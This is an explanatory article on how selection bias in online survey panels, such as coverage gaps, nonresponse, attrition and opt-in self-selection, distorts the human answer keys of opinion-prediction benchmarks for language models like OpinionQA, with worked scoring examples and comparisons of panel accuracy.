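# Selection bias in online survey panels and its effect on tests of how well language models predict opinion

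## What does an opinion-prediction benchmark measure, and where do its correct answers come from?

An opinion-prediction benchmark scores a language model by how closely its predictions match people's survey answers. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue a passage, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. If a model could predict opinion well, researchers could use it to try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews, or to fill in answers that respondents skipped.

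The correct answers in an opinion-prediction benchmark come from people who filled in a survey, nowadays mostly online, rather than from fixed rules as in arithmetic. Their opinions may differ from those of the public they are meant to represent. Survey researchers call the systematic part of that difference that arises from who ends up answering selection bias. How this bias can enter the benchmark's answers, and therefore a model's score, depends on how the benchmark works.

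### From poll question to test item

Much of the later work builds on OpinionQA, a dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions come from 15 polls that Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a standing group of randomly selected US adults. The topics include guns, driverless cars, privacy, race and family life. Each poll had between 67 and 139 questions and between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents.

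Poll questions need some editing before a model can answer them, because people see the questions in order and remember the earlier ones, while the model gets each question alone. Santurkar and colleagues rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and dropped those whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Where Pew had asked the same thing about a list, such as how much money or exercise affects your happiness, they made each entry a separate question. One question, from a June 2019 poll, asks how much people feel they understand what companies do with the data collected about them. The options are "A great deal", "Some", "Very little" and "Nothing", plus a refusal.

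The key for that item is a set of shares: so many per cent for "A great deal", so many for "Some". These shares are the reference distribution, meaning the human answers that the benchmark treats as correct. The formula is

D(q) = Σ w_h F(h,q)

where q is the question, h is one respondent, and the sum runs over all the respondents in the set. F(h,q) is the answer that h chose, written as a row of numbers with a 1 under the chosen option and a 0 under each of the others. The weight w_h is the fraction of the total that this person counts for, and all the weights add up to 1.

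Suppose four people answer: one picks "A great deal", two pick "Some", nobody picks the third option and one picks "Nothing". With equal weights of 0.25, the shares are 0.25, 0.50, 0 and 0.25. Now suppose the person who picked "Nothing" belongs to a group that the poll reached too rarely, so the pollster gives them a weight of 0.4 and the others 0.2 each. The shares become 0.20, 0.40, 0 and 0.40. The correct answer for "Nothing" has risen from 25% to 40%, although all four people gave the same answers as before.

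OpinionQA uses the weights that Pew supplies with its data, but later users of the same questions do not always do so. In *RADIUS*, a set of measures for judging simulated surveys, Łajewska, Davidson and colleagues (2026) give the human counts for an OpinionQA question about satisfaction with one's social life. The counts add up to 9,834, the number of people who took that poll, so each person counted once.

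For a subgroup's key, the sum includes only that group's members. OpinionQA does this for 60 groups defined by traits such as party, age, income and religion.

Santurkar and colleagues wanted to learn whose opinions a model expresses when nobody tells it whom to speak for, not to rank models. They called their dataset, OpinionQA, a probe and warned developers against optimising for it blindly. In that default setting the model is not really predicting anyone's answers, and the researchers look at whose answers its own resemble. The model is asked to predict only when the prompt names a population or a group. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) later combined 100 of the contentious OpinionQA questions with two other question sets and ranked five models by how well they reproduced the answers of particular groups, such as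 Republicans or women.

### Populations, groups and single people

"Predicting opinion" can mean three different jobs, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

A model may have to predict what share of a whole population, such as all US adults, would give each answer. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports a recent attempt at Pew that used "digital twins", models that answer in place of particular people. The resulting synthetic surveys estimated public opinion poorly.

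The target may also be the share of a subgroup that gives each answer. *SimBench* (2025) is one such benchmark, with questions from many domains. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), which catalogues ways of validating simulated respondents, describes models trained on SubPOP, a collection of recorded subgroup shares. Their predictions were 38 to 54% closer to the human shares than those of models that were only prompted, even for polls and groups that were not in the training data.

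The remaining task is to predict one person's answer. The same catalogue describes a dataset in which 2,058 people answered 500 questions over four rounds. Researchers build a twin of each person from the first three rounds and test it on answers they have held back. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026), a review of the field, reports results from an experiment by Park and colleagues with 1,052 US adults. The model got 60.4% of the held-back answers right when given only a person's demographic traits, and 72.8% when given an interview and earlier survey answers. When asked again, people matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so 79.5% is a more sensible practical ceiling for the model than perfect accuracy.

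Accurate prediction of a population's overall shares is weak evidence that a model can predict the shares within groups. In an example from Hou and Wang, 30% of one half of a population agrees with a statement, and 70% of the other half does. A model that predicts 50% for both halves gets the overall figure exactly right but misses the 40-point difference between them.

Selection bias also affects tests of individual answers and tests of group shares differently. When a model predicts one person's answer, the answer that person recorded is the correct one to score against, even if the panel is unrepresentative (careless answers aside). Selection bias becomes a problem only when someone averages the model's accuracy across the panel and treats the result as its accuracy for the public. When a model predicts the share of people who give each answer, the correct share itself depends on who is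 in the sample.

### Getting a prediction out of a model

A model does not come with a prediction attached, and researchers have several ways of extracting one.

The oldest way to get a prediction from a language model is to read off its answer probabilities. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers show it the question with the options lettered A to D and look at the probabilities of those four letters as the next token. Suppose these are 0.12, 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06. They sum to 0.60 because other tokens have the remaining probability, so researchers divide each by 0.60 to get predicted shares of 0.20, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. OpinionQA uses this method and handles refusals separately.

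A more direct way is to ask for stated percentages: the model writes out what share of the group would choose each option.

Researchers can also create synthetic respondents by prompting a model to answer as a person of a given age, sex, state, party and perhaps much more. They repeat this with many descriptions and add up the answers. Łajewska and colleagues did this with 1,000 descriptions and the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the question about social life, one set of synthetic respondents chose the same option in 919 of 999 valid answers (92%). Among the 9,834 real people, 4,590 (47%) chose it.

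The method used to get a model's answers can matter more than the choice of model. Meister and colleagues measured GPT-4's average total variation distance from the human shares, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible score. The distance was 0.229 when the model stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 sample answers, and 0.550 when the researchers read its next-token probabilities for the answers. Splitting every question evenly among its options would have scored 0.363, which is better than the third method but worse than the first two. A side experiment suggests why the third method did so poorly. The prompt told the model how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip, and the next-token probabilities were far from the stated odds even though the model could repeat those odds.

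The split persists in newer models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, compared stated percentages with answer probabilities on the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes. Averaged over three open-weight models, the two methods disagreed about the most popular answer on 37% of the questions. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, tried eight methods on ten models and produced 32 million simulated answers. Asking for percentages consistently matched the answer shares of subgroups best, but making the model pick one of the valid options usually worked better for matching individuals. A benchmark score therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model, so two published scores for one model may not be comparable.

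*Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites an argument by Doudkin that agreement with published survey totals cannot show whether a model simulated respondents or only estimated the totals. The model may even have seen those totals in training. Because of this concern, Ahnert and colleagues added the 2025 German election, whose survey results most of their models could not have seen.

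### From two sets of shares to a score

In an invented example, the human shares for the question about companies and personal data are 0.20 for "A great deal", 0.40 for "Some", 0.30 for "Very little" and 0.10 for "Nothing". The table compares three predictions with these shares.

| | A great deal | Some | Very little | Nothing | Total variation | 1-Wasserstein | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
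| Human sample | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | | | |
| Model X | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Model Y | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For Model X the differences are 0.10, 0, 0 and 0.10, and half their sum is 0.10. This means 10% of the answers would have to move to another option to make the two sets equal. The sum is halved because each move changes the shares of two options and so appears in the sum twice.

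Model Y also gets 0.10, although its mistake looks milder. It moved a tenth of the answers from "A great deal" to the neighbouring "Some", while Model X moved them to the far end of the scale. Total variation distance ignores the order of the options. Santurkar and colleagues rejected it for OpinionQA for this reason and chose the 1-Wasserstein distance, which also counts how far the answers move. If the options are numbered 1 to 4, Model X moves 0.10 of the answers three steps, for a distance of 0.30, and Model Y moves 0.10 of them one step, for a distance of 0.10. When several shares differ, it is easier to take running totals from the left for each distribution and add up the gaps between them. The even split has running totals of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, and the survey has 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, so the distance is 0.30.

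OpinionQA's alignment score turns this distance into a mark between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − WD / (N − 1)]

WD is the 1-Wasserstein distance, and N is the number of answer options, not counting refusal. With four options, the largest possible distance is 3, which occurs when all respondents choose the option at one end and the model assigns all its probability to the option at the other. Model X's distance is 0.30, so its score is 1 − 0.30/3 = 0.90. A last option such as "Neither" has no natural place in the order, so OpinionQA gives it the average position of the others.

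The even split also has an alignment score of 0.90, the same as Model X, even though it uses no knowledge of the question and its total variation distance is twice as large. Alignment scores cluster near the top of the scale, so small differences can be important. When Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models with Americans of different ideologies and incomes, all the scores fell between 0.66 and 0.83, and most models matched the overall public about as well as Democrats match Republicans on climate change.

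A model's score also depends on how the human answers are spread over the options. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and territories by how closely the percentages stated by one model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, matched the answers of people there. Mongolia came second, although the model was trained on virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly over the options, and the model's stated percentages tend to be spread evenly too.

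Neither distance suits every question. Total variation suits a choice among parties, which have no agreed order, and Ahnert and colleagues use it for vote choice but keep 1-Wasserstein for ordered scales. *SimBench* also uses total variation. A low distance can still hide the error a reader would care about most. On one question in Łajewska and colleagues' study, the distance was 0.08, but the humans favoured the first statement, 2,603 to 2,256, while the synthetic respondents favoured the second.

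### Whose opinions the key records

All these measures take the human shares as given. But a survey is meant to describe a larger group of people, its target population, such as all adults in a country or the likely voters in an election. *Evaluating Survey Quality in Today's Complex Environment* (Baker, Brick and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, advises readers to ask first whether most members of that population had a chance of being selected. A benchmark's target population is the group its reference distribution is meant to describe, which is not always clear from the benchmark's name.

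Online surveys mostly draw on one of two kinds of panel. A probability-based panel recruits by random selection, for instance from a list of home addresses. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* notes that the chance of each address getting an invitation is known, but the chance that the person invited will join, or keep answering after joining, is not. People join an opt-in panel by finding it through advertisements or reward sites and signing themselves up, usually for pay, rather than by random invitation. Some opt-in samples use no standing panel and recruit people on a website for a single survey. The American Trends Panel is probability-based, and Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) still describes it as a panel of randomly selected adults. OpinionQA takes its correct answers from this panel, so it has one of the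 better kinds of answer key.

The word "benchmark" can cause confusion because survey researchers were already using it to mean a trusted outside number for checking a survey. Pew Research Center gives the example of the 2020 presidential election, in which Donald Trump received 47% of the vote by the official tally. A survey that put him at 42% would have an error of −5 points. Such numbers come from official records or very large government surveys, and Pew regards even these as approximations. From here on, "benchmark" means a test of language models, and "known figure" means the outside number used to check a survey.

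Both fields also use the term "ground truth", but they mean different things by it. Pew's methodologists treat a panel's answers as an estimate, and the ground truth is the known figure they compare it with to see how far off it is. Meister and colleagues use the term for the answers of Pew's respondents, so their standard for correctness is the kind of data that Pew's methodologists check for error. Most opinion questions have no known figure to check against. For example, no government office counts how many people feel they understand what companies do with their data.

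Hou and Wang distinguish three sets of answers that a benchmark score tends to merge: those the target population would give, those the survey recorded, and those the model produced. The score compares the last two. If the benchmark uses unweighted answers, it measures the model's distance from the people who responded. Weighted answers can make the score informative about the population, but only to the extent that the weights correct for who responded. Readers usually want the distance between the model and the public, and the write-ups encourage them to think they have it. Santurkar and colleagues conclude that no model fully represents "the general populace (of survey respondents)". The qualification in parentheses is accurate, but others drop it when they repeat the finding.

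Baker and colleagues point out that people who distrust requests for personal information may be reluctant to join an online panel. Suppose such people are also more likely to answer the invented question by saying that they understand nothing about what companies do with their data, and suppose the public's true shares are 0.10, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20. Model X predicted exactly these shares, but the benchmark gives it 0.90, the same as an even split and lower than Model Y.

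## Who is missing from online panels, and who is over-represented?

Some people may be missing from an online survey because they distrust requests for personal information. Others have no internet connection, many more throw the invitation away, and some join a panel but later leave it. Different kinds of people drop out at each stage, so each stage can bias the results in a different direction.

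### From an address to an answer

Pew Research Center reports how many people its American Trends Panel loses at each stage. Since 2018 it has recruited members from random addresses on the US Postal Service's list of homes; before that, it dialled random phone numbers. Pew says the list covers an estimated 90 to 98% of the population. The rest cannot be invited, which causes coverage error if their opinions differ from everyone else's. Pew also interviews only in English and Spanish, and its target population excludes adults who live in institutions such as prisons.

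Each chosen household gets a letter with some cash. The letter asks the adult with the next birthday to take a survey, which ends with an invitation to join the panel. The table follows 1,000 people chosen this way up to the panel's August 2026 survey.

| Stage | Share who get through | People left out of 1,000 chosen | Error that can arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer the recruitment survey | 12% | 120 | Nonresponse at recruitment |
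| Agree to join the panel | 74% | 89 | Nonresponse at recruitment |
| Are still active when the August survey begins | 40% | 36 | Attrition |
| Answer the August survey | 92% | 33 | Nonresponse to the survey |

Multiplying the four shares gives about 0.033, which Pew reports as a cumulative response rate of 3%. By far the biggest loss comes at the start, when 88% of the people chosen do not answer the recruitment survey. The same document gives a response rate of 92% for the August survey, and a reader who sees only that figure will think nearly everyone answered.

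Attrition is the loss of people who had already agreed to join, and Pew causes some of it. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew stops sending invitations to members who skip a yearly update of their personal details, and it occasionally retires members from over-represented groups, such as the highly educated.

The members who stay may also change, because taking surveys month after month can make them more interested in the topics. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning, and Dorene Asare-Marfo, who manages the panel, discusses it in an interview with Gramlich (2024), *Q&A*. A 2021 check found no sign that conditioning had distorted estimates of news consumption, party support or voting, although joining the panel did slightly raise voter registration.

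Opt-in panels lose people at similar stages, but they don't start from a list of addresses. The error at sign-up is usually called self-selection. Nobody knows how many people saw an advertisement for the panel and scrolled past it, so nobody can calculate a figure comparable to Pew's 3%. Hopkins and Gorton (2024), in *On the Internet, No One Knows You're an Activist*, judge that the fraction of the population available to such surveys is unclear but probably small.

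It would therefore be unfair to hold the 3% against the American Trends Panel, since opt-in panels have no better figure. But random selection does not guarantee a good poll. Courtney Kennedy, Pew Research Center's vice president of methods, mentions in the center's *Q&A* on threats to polling that some recent election polls used random samples but were still far off because the pollsters had weighted them badly. She also says that opt-in polls can give similar results to random ones when the aim is only to measure what all adults think on a topic. Opt-in polls do worse on young adults and on rare behaviours.

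### People without the internet

In 2000, 52% of US adults used the internet, so an online survey would have missed nearly half the public. By 2026 the share had reached 97%, according to Pew Research Center. Adults who are older, have lower incomes or have less education are more likely to be offline. About 11% of people aged 65 and over do not use the internet, compared with 9% of those with incomes under $30,000 and 7% of those whose education ended at high school or earlier. The figure is also 7% for Black adults and 5% for people in rural areas. It is about 1% for adults under 50 and for college graduates.

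Gaps in internet access are much wider across the world. The ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, estimates that 76% of the world's people use the internet and 2 billion do not (ITU, 2026). The share online is 93% in high-income countries but 32% in low-income ones. It is 82% in urban areas and 63% in rural ones, and slightly higher among men than women.

How much this distorts a survey depends on how many people are offline and how different their answers would be. Let p be the offline share. The average for the whole population is then (1 − p) times the online average plus p times the offline average. An online-only survey finds just the online average, so its error is the difference between the two:

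error = p × (online average − offline average)

Grotophorst, Dutwin and Bilgen (2023), in *Ensuring Coverage of the Non-Internet Population in Probability-Based Panels*, a brief from the research organisation NORC, report that 71% of internet users own stocks, compared with 28% of non-users. An online-only survey would overstate stock ownership by this 43-point gap multiplied by the share of adults who are offline. With the same gap, the error would be about 1.3 points if 3% of adults were offline, 3 points at the 2021 US share of 7%, and 29 points in a country where 68% of people are offline.

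The size of the gap between online and offline people depends on the question. Grotophorst and colleagues describe offline US households as less trusting of politicians, less engaged in politics, more religious and more sceptical of science. *Internet Coverage Bias in Web Surveys in Europe* (Gaia, Sala and Respi, 2025) reviews similar findings from other countries. German internet users are more interested in politics than Germans who are offline, and Dutch users are less likely than their offline counterparts to be religious or to support Christian parties. But a Dutch study found no significant difference in personality traits or leisure activities.

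Gaia and colleagues also used face-to-face interviews from 2010 to 2019 in the United Kingdom and the 27 current EU countries to compare averages for internet users with averages for all respondents. The differences were largest for age, education and life satisfaction and negligible for some other variables. Most of the differences shrank over the decade.

Two studies seem to disagree about how much bias comes from leaving out people who are offline. In the US, Dutwin and Buskirk compared online and offline people on 542 variables and found 122 on which one group's figure was at least double the other's. They calculated that leaving out offline people would bias more than 100 variables by at least 5%, and several by as much as 9%. In Australia, Kocar and Biddle found significant differences between the two groups on more than half of their variables, but concluded that the resulting errors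 were minor on average.

Part of the contrast probably comes from the units. Dutwin and Buskirk's percentages are almost certainly relative to the figure being estimated, so a 9% bias on a true share of 20% is less than two percentage points. With under a tenth of the population offline, an error of 9 percentage points would need a gap of more than 90 points between people online and people offline.

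With 3% of US adults offline, the formula limits the error for the whole population to 3 points, because two shares cannot differ by more than 100 points. For most opinions the error will be well below 1 point. Some researchers argue that the problem will not fade as more people go online, because those who remain offline become more and more unusual, but this limit holds however unusual they are. The error can be larger for a group. Among people aged 65 and over, 11% are offline, so a 43-point gap between those online and those offline would produce an error of nearly 5 points. Errors within groups are a concern for OpinionQA, which scores age and income groups separately.

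### Having the internet and answering online

A probability-based panel can include offline people if it gives them some way to answer. Pew has tried three ways. It mailed them paper questionnaires from 2014 to 2016, then lent them tablets with a data plan until early 2024, and now lets every new member choose between the web and a phone interview. Asare-Marfo told Gramlich that Pew stopped using the tablets because they brought in fewer offline Americans than it had hoped. Pew ran all the polls used in OpinionQA while it was lending tablets, when every panel member had to answer online.

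Grotophorst and colleagues suggest that offering free tablets has had disappointing results because many offline people do not want to be online. In a 2021 government survey, 58% of offline households said their main reason for not using the internet at home was that they did not need it or were not interested, while only 18% said it cost too much. European studies found that offline people joined panels less often than others even when the equipment was free. Offline people who did accept a device went on to take fewer surveys.

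The brief recommends phone interviews instead. NORC has a stake in that advice, since its panel, AmeriSpeak, offers them, but Pew came to the same conclusion. Grotophorst and colleagues also cite evidence that including offline people improves results in a way that weighting cannot. Weighting, which counts some online people more heavily, would work just as well if offline people had the same opinions as online people of the same age and education.

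In Pew's August 2026 survey, 169 of the 5,166 respondents (3.3%) answered by phone. That is close to the offline share of the population, although some of the phone respondents may have internet access and prefer the phone.

A different Pew survey suggests that access is now the smaller part of the problem. The National Public Opinion Reference Survey draws a fresh random sample each year, and Pew uses it to check and adjust its panel. According to Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology*, letters went to 19,860 addresses with two $1 bills, a link to the online questionnaire and a phone number. Households that did not respond got reminders, and later a paper questionnaire with a $5 bill.

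Of the 5,511 people who took part, 2,473 answered online, 344 by phone and 2,694 (49%) on paper. The same survey found that 97% of adults use the internet, so most of the people who answered on paper must have been able to go online.

The 49% probably overstates how many people dislike online surveys. The paper questionnaire went only to households that had not yet answered, and it came with more money and another reminder. Some of those households might have answered online if Pew had sent them the extra $5 with a link. Even so, the response rate was about 13% counting only online answers, compared with 30% for all three methods together.

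That is about ten times the cumulative response rate of the American Trends Panel, which is one reason Pew uses the survey's results on party, religion and internet use to weight the panel. But 70% of the households gave no answer. Pew recorded only 64 explicit refusals, while 12,862 households returned nothing.

### Who joins, and how political they are

The vast majority of online surveys use opt-in panels, according to *Who are the online panelists* (Legleye, Chauvet and colleagues, 2025). Members of these panels sign up themselves instead of being sampled from a list of addresses. They differ from the public in education, in their interest in politics and, depending on the vendor, in which political side they support.

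The most familiar gap in online panels is the shortage of people with less education. When Pew Research Center examined ten online samples in 2016, people with a high school education or less made up 21% of respondents on average before weighting, about half their true share. Many samples also had too many white people and people aged 65 and over. Other kinds of US surveys tend to have the same faults.

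Interest in politics is harder to check in a sample because no census measures it. Hopkins and Gorton measured it by comparing panel members with official records. Their panel, run with the survey firm Civiqs from 2020 to 2022, had 11,000 unpaid members in Pennsylvania. About half were already registered with Civiqs, and the rest joined through advertisements on Facebook, Google and Instagram.

The panel had roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, but its members were unusually active in politics. Among the members whom Hopkins and Gorton found in the state's voter files, 87% had voted in the 2018 midterm election, compared with 58% in Pennsylvania. In the 2020 primary, the figures were 72% and 34%. Members were also far more likely than other Pennsylvanians to have given money to a campaign or attended a Trump rally.

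The panel under-represented young people and ethnic minorities, especially Black and Latino voters without a college degree. It also over-represented activists. Hopkins and Gorton tried to correct this by aiming their recruitment at less engaged people, but few joined.

Because members were unpaid, the panel probably attracted people who enjoy giving their views on politics. A paid panel gives other people a reason to sign up, so the gap in turnout may be smaller there. Hopkins and Gorton think the wish to express an opinion still partly motivates members when pay is modest.

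Having too many politically engaged people on a panel can distort the answers even when the parties are in balance. Hopkins and Gorton's panelists hardly changed their minds about whom to vote for during a campaign, even compared with members of a more representative national panel. A benchmark built on such people would underrepresent voters who waver. Their answers would probably also follow party lines more closely than the public's, so a model that exaggerates the differences between Democrats and Republicans might be penalized less than it should be.

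Online panels vary in their political lean. The Pennsylvania panel had too few young people and ethnic minorities, groups that tend to vote Democratic in the US, yet it was split about evenly between the parties, so other imbalances must have shifted it toward the Democrats. Much academic research relies on websites such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people take part in studies or do small tasks for pay. MTurk respondents have a reputation for being young and liberal, but a lean found on one site may not hold on another.

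*Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (2026) compared 13,053 respondents from nine sources against the 2020 American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of voters. Vendors that fill demographic quotas (a set number of places for each kind of person), such as Lucid and Forthright, came closer to the public than the others on both demographic traits and attitudes. However, their respondents tended to answer less carefully.

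### When opinions affect who answers

A pollster can see when a sample has too few young people and can largely fix it, as long as the young people who answered have similar opinions to those who did not. The problem is harder to fix when people with different opinions respond at different rates, even when they are alike in every trait the pollster knows. Statisticians call this non-ignorable selection.

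Suppose half of a group of 1,000 adults are under 50. If asked how much they understand about what companies do with their data, 20% of the younger half and 40% of the older half would say "Nothing", so the true share for the whole group is 30%.

In the first version of the survey, only age affects who answers, and 4% of younger people and 2% of older people respond. In the second version, age has no effect of its own. Only 2% of people who would say "Nothing" respond, perhaps because they are wary of handing over more data, compared with 4% of everyone else.

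| What affects the response rate | Younger respondents | Of whom say "Nothing" | Older respondents | Of whom say "Nothing" | Share before weighting | Share after weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 20 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 27% | 30% |
| The answer | 18 | 2 | 16 | 4 | 18% | 18% |

In the first survey, older people make up a third of the sample but half of the population, so the pollster counts each of them twice and gets the right result. In the second survey, the two age groups are already almost equal in size, so there is hardly anything to correct. A pollster who judged the samples by age would prefer the second, even though its estimate stays 12 points too low.

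Real samples can mislead in the same way. Pew Research Center examined ten samples in 2016 and found that how closely a sample matched the population on gender, age, race and education did little to predict the accuracy of its estimates. This would happen if people's likelihood of taking part depended on how they would answer, though careless or dishonest answers could also contribute.

The formula for offline people also works for people who do not answer, but p, the share of people missing, is now about 0.97 instead of 0.03. If people who respond differ by 5 points from those who do not, the unweighted result will be off by nearly 5 points. Weighting can remove the part of this error that known traits explain. Pew now weights its panel on volunteering, religion, party and voting as well as on age and education, because people who volunteer or vote may also be more willing to answer surveys.

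The link between people's opinions and their willingness to respond can also change over time. If supporters of a party respond more eagerly after good news for their side, a poll will show a swing in opinion that never happened. Hopkins and Gorton tested this in an experiment before and after the November 2021 election and found no evidence that good or bad news for a party changed its supporters' willingness to respond. Their panel members were unusually committed, so the result may not hold for people who follow politics less closely.

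## How far off are online panels, and why does a larger sample not help?

Researchers can measure the combined effect of these losses only on questions for which the population figure is known. Most of these questions are about facts and behaviour, such as voting or receiving food stamps, so they give only indirect evidence of the effect on opinion questions.

### Pew's test of six samples

Pew Research Center published the fullest US test in 2023. In June and July 2021, its methodologists Andrew Mercer and Arnold Lau gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 US adults in six samples of about 5,000 each. Three samples came from probability-based panels, including the American Trends Panel. The other three were opt-in samples, one from a marketplace that pools many panels, one from a single panel, and one from a mix of both kinds of source. Pew does not name the vendors. The opt-in samples had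 quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education. Pew then weighted all six samples the same way.

Mercer and Lau checked 28 questions on voting, health, work, family and living conditions against government surveys and official records. For each question, they averaged the errors over the answer options. In their made-up example about smoking, the survey's shares for the four answers are off by 6, 5, 3 and 8 percentage points, an average of 5.5. The total variation distance is half the sum of these errors, or 11 points. Their averages therefore look smaller than the total variation distances in papers on language models, except on questions with two options, where the two measures are equal.

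The probability-based panels were off by 2.6 points on average (2.3, 3.0 and 2.5 individually) and the opt-in samples by 5.8 (6.4, 6.1 and 5.0). The worst probability-based panel was more accurate than the best opt-in sample. Chance explains little of either figure, since a simple random sample of 5,000 would be off by only about 0.6 points on average for an evenly split question.

The table shows average errors in percentage points. The group rows cover the 25 questions that have a known figure for each group. For some groups, Pew reports only a range.

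| Group | Probability-based panels | Opt-in samples |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (28 questions) | 2.6 | 5.8 |
| Ages 18 to 29 | 3.6 | 11.2 |
| Ages 30 to 64 | 1.7 to 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Ages 65 and over | 1.7 to 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Hispanic adults | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Black adults | 3.8 | 7.2 |
| White adults | 1.7 to 2.6 | 5.8 |

The opt-in samples were nearly as accurate as the probability-based panels for people aged 65 and over, but their error was about four times as large for people under 30. A benchmark that used young adults' answers from an opt-in sample would rely on the least accurate part of that sample.

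Selection bias explains only part of the error in opt-in panels. Pew attributes much of the error to insincere respondents who say yes to almost everything and often give a false age or ethnicity. The 5.8 points therefore measure total error, and nobody knows how much of it is selection bias.

The errors also vary widely between questions. According to Pew, the opt-in samples overestimated the share of adults who had received food stamps by an average of 16 points and underestimated the share who had worked for pay in the previous week by 12. But they were accurate on citizenship and on how the 2020 vote split between the candidates. Pew's weights include party affiliation, which probably explains much of the accuracy on vote choice.

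The opt-in samples estimated turnout more accurately than the probability-based panels. All three probability-based panels overstated 2020 turnout by 8 or 9 points, although Pew's weights already corrected for voter registration and volunteering. Two of the opt-in samples came within 1 point, and the third was 3 points too high. This fits the idea that pay attracts people who have little interest in politics. The results also mean that even probability-based panels, the generally better kind used for OpinionQA, still have too many politically active people after weighting.

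### Comparisons that are kinder to opt-in samples

Most earlier studies agree with Pew. *The Accuracy of Measurements* (MacInnis, Krosnick and colleagues, 2018) compared survey results with 40 known figures and found random samples the most accurate, followed by mixtures of random and opt-in samples, then opt-in samples alone. *Opt-in Online Research*, a 2026 conference talk by the pollster Gary Langer, lists nine studies that found opt-in samples less accurate on political and social attitudes and behaviour.

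The 2022 Collaborative Midterm Survey gave a more mixed result. Its organisers interviewed 19,820 people by phone and online around that year's US congressional elections, using several kinds of random sample and four opt-in sources. Enns, Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Recurring Large-Scale Benchmarking Survey*, weighted every sample by race and ethnicity, education, age, gender and region, and compared it with three known figures.

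Republicans won 51.4% of the votes cast for the two main parties in the election for the House of Representatives. Their share was 51.2% in the random samples of adults and 48.8% in the opt-in samples. The opt-in samples were somewhat closer on the number of children born since 2012, which the researchers checked against birth records. The random samples were closer on internet access, because three of the four opt-in sources understated how many households pay for a connection.

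Enns and colleagues then drew 500 sets of 1,000 respondents for each of several mixtures of random and opt-in samples. For births, the best mixture was about 30% random and 70% opt-in, but for the House vote and internet access it was best to use only the random samples. A researcher who checked only one of these figures could have chosen the wrong mixture for the others.

The least accurate estimate of the House vote, 44.8% Republican, also came from random samples. The organisers contacted registered voters by post and text message, but only 6% of those contacted by post and 0.8% of those contacted by text took part.

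Enns, Goranson and colleagues (2023), in *We Replicated Pew Research Center's Recent Benchmarking Study*, put 25 of Pew's 28 questions to 4,047 members of the panel run by Verasight, a survey company that Peter Enns co-founded and so has a stake in. They report smaller errors than in any of Pew's three opt-in samples, and within about 1.5 points of those in the probability-based panels. However, they compared answers from 2023 with known figures from Pew's 2021 study, and they used different weights. Verasight also recruits some members through random addresses and text messages, so the result is weak evidence about panels whose members all sign up on their own.

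In Slovenia, an opt-in panel was almost as accurate as a probability-based one. *Evaluating probability and nonprobability online panels* (Vehovar and Čehovin, 2026) compared one panel of each kind with large, high-quality surveys on 1,034 items. It measured relative bias, the error as a percentage of the known figure. An error of 2 percentage points is a relative bias of 40% if the known figure is 5%, but only 4% if it is 50%. The median relative bias was 14% for the probability-based panel and 16% for the opt-in panel.

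Vehovar and Čehovin also recalculated Pew's results in this way and got 12% and 29%. So the probability-based panels did about equally well in the two countries, and the difference is in the opt-in samples. The Slovenian study included only one opt-in panel, so it is hard to tell whether Slovenia has better opt-in panels in general or the researchers happened to use a good one.

Their study also has evidence on opinions, which is rare. One set of questions came from the European Social Survey, which mostly asks about attitudes, and here too the probability-based panel had a median relative bias of 14%. This gives no reason to think that opinions are free of the errors that affect facts. But the comparison survey was conducted face to face with a response rate of 54%, so it has errors of its own, and some people answer differently when an interviewer is present.

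The two Slovenian panels also erred in the same direction. Members of the probability-based panel were less happy, less trusting, less religious and further to the left than respondents to the traditional surveys, and these differences were larger for the opt-in panel. Two online panels can therefore produce similar results even when both are wrong.

*Probability-Based vs. Non-Probability Online Panel Surveys* compared the two kinds of panel after an Austrian election. It found both accurate, and the opt-in kind somewhat better at reaching people who had not voted. *Comparing the Accuracy of Univariate, Bivariate, and Multivariate Estimates* (Rohr, Silber and Felderer, 2025) compared eight surveys in Germany. The opt-in surveys were clearly less accurate on single shares and averages, but the difference was smaller for relationships between variables, such as the correlation between two answers.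 A benchmark that scores language models on the shares they predict therefore relies on the kind of estimate for which opt-in surveys did worst.

Probability-based panels have large relative errors too. *Data Quality in Estimates from Probability-Based Online Panels* (Ivanovska, Bosnjak and Vehovar, 2026) combined 44 studies from 12 countries and found an average relative bias of 23%. The bias was about 19 percentage points higher for very sensitive topics than for non-sensitive ones.

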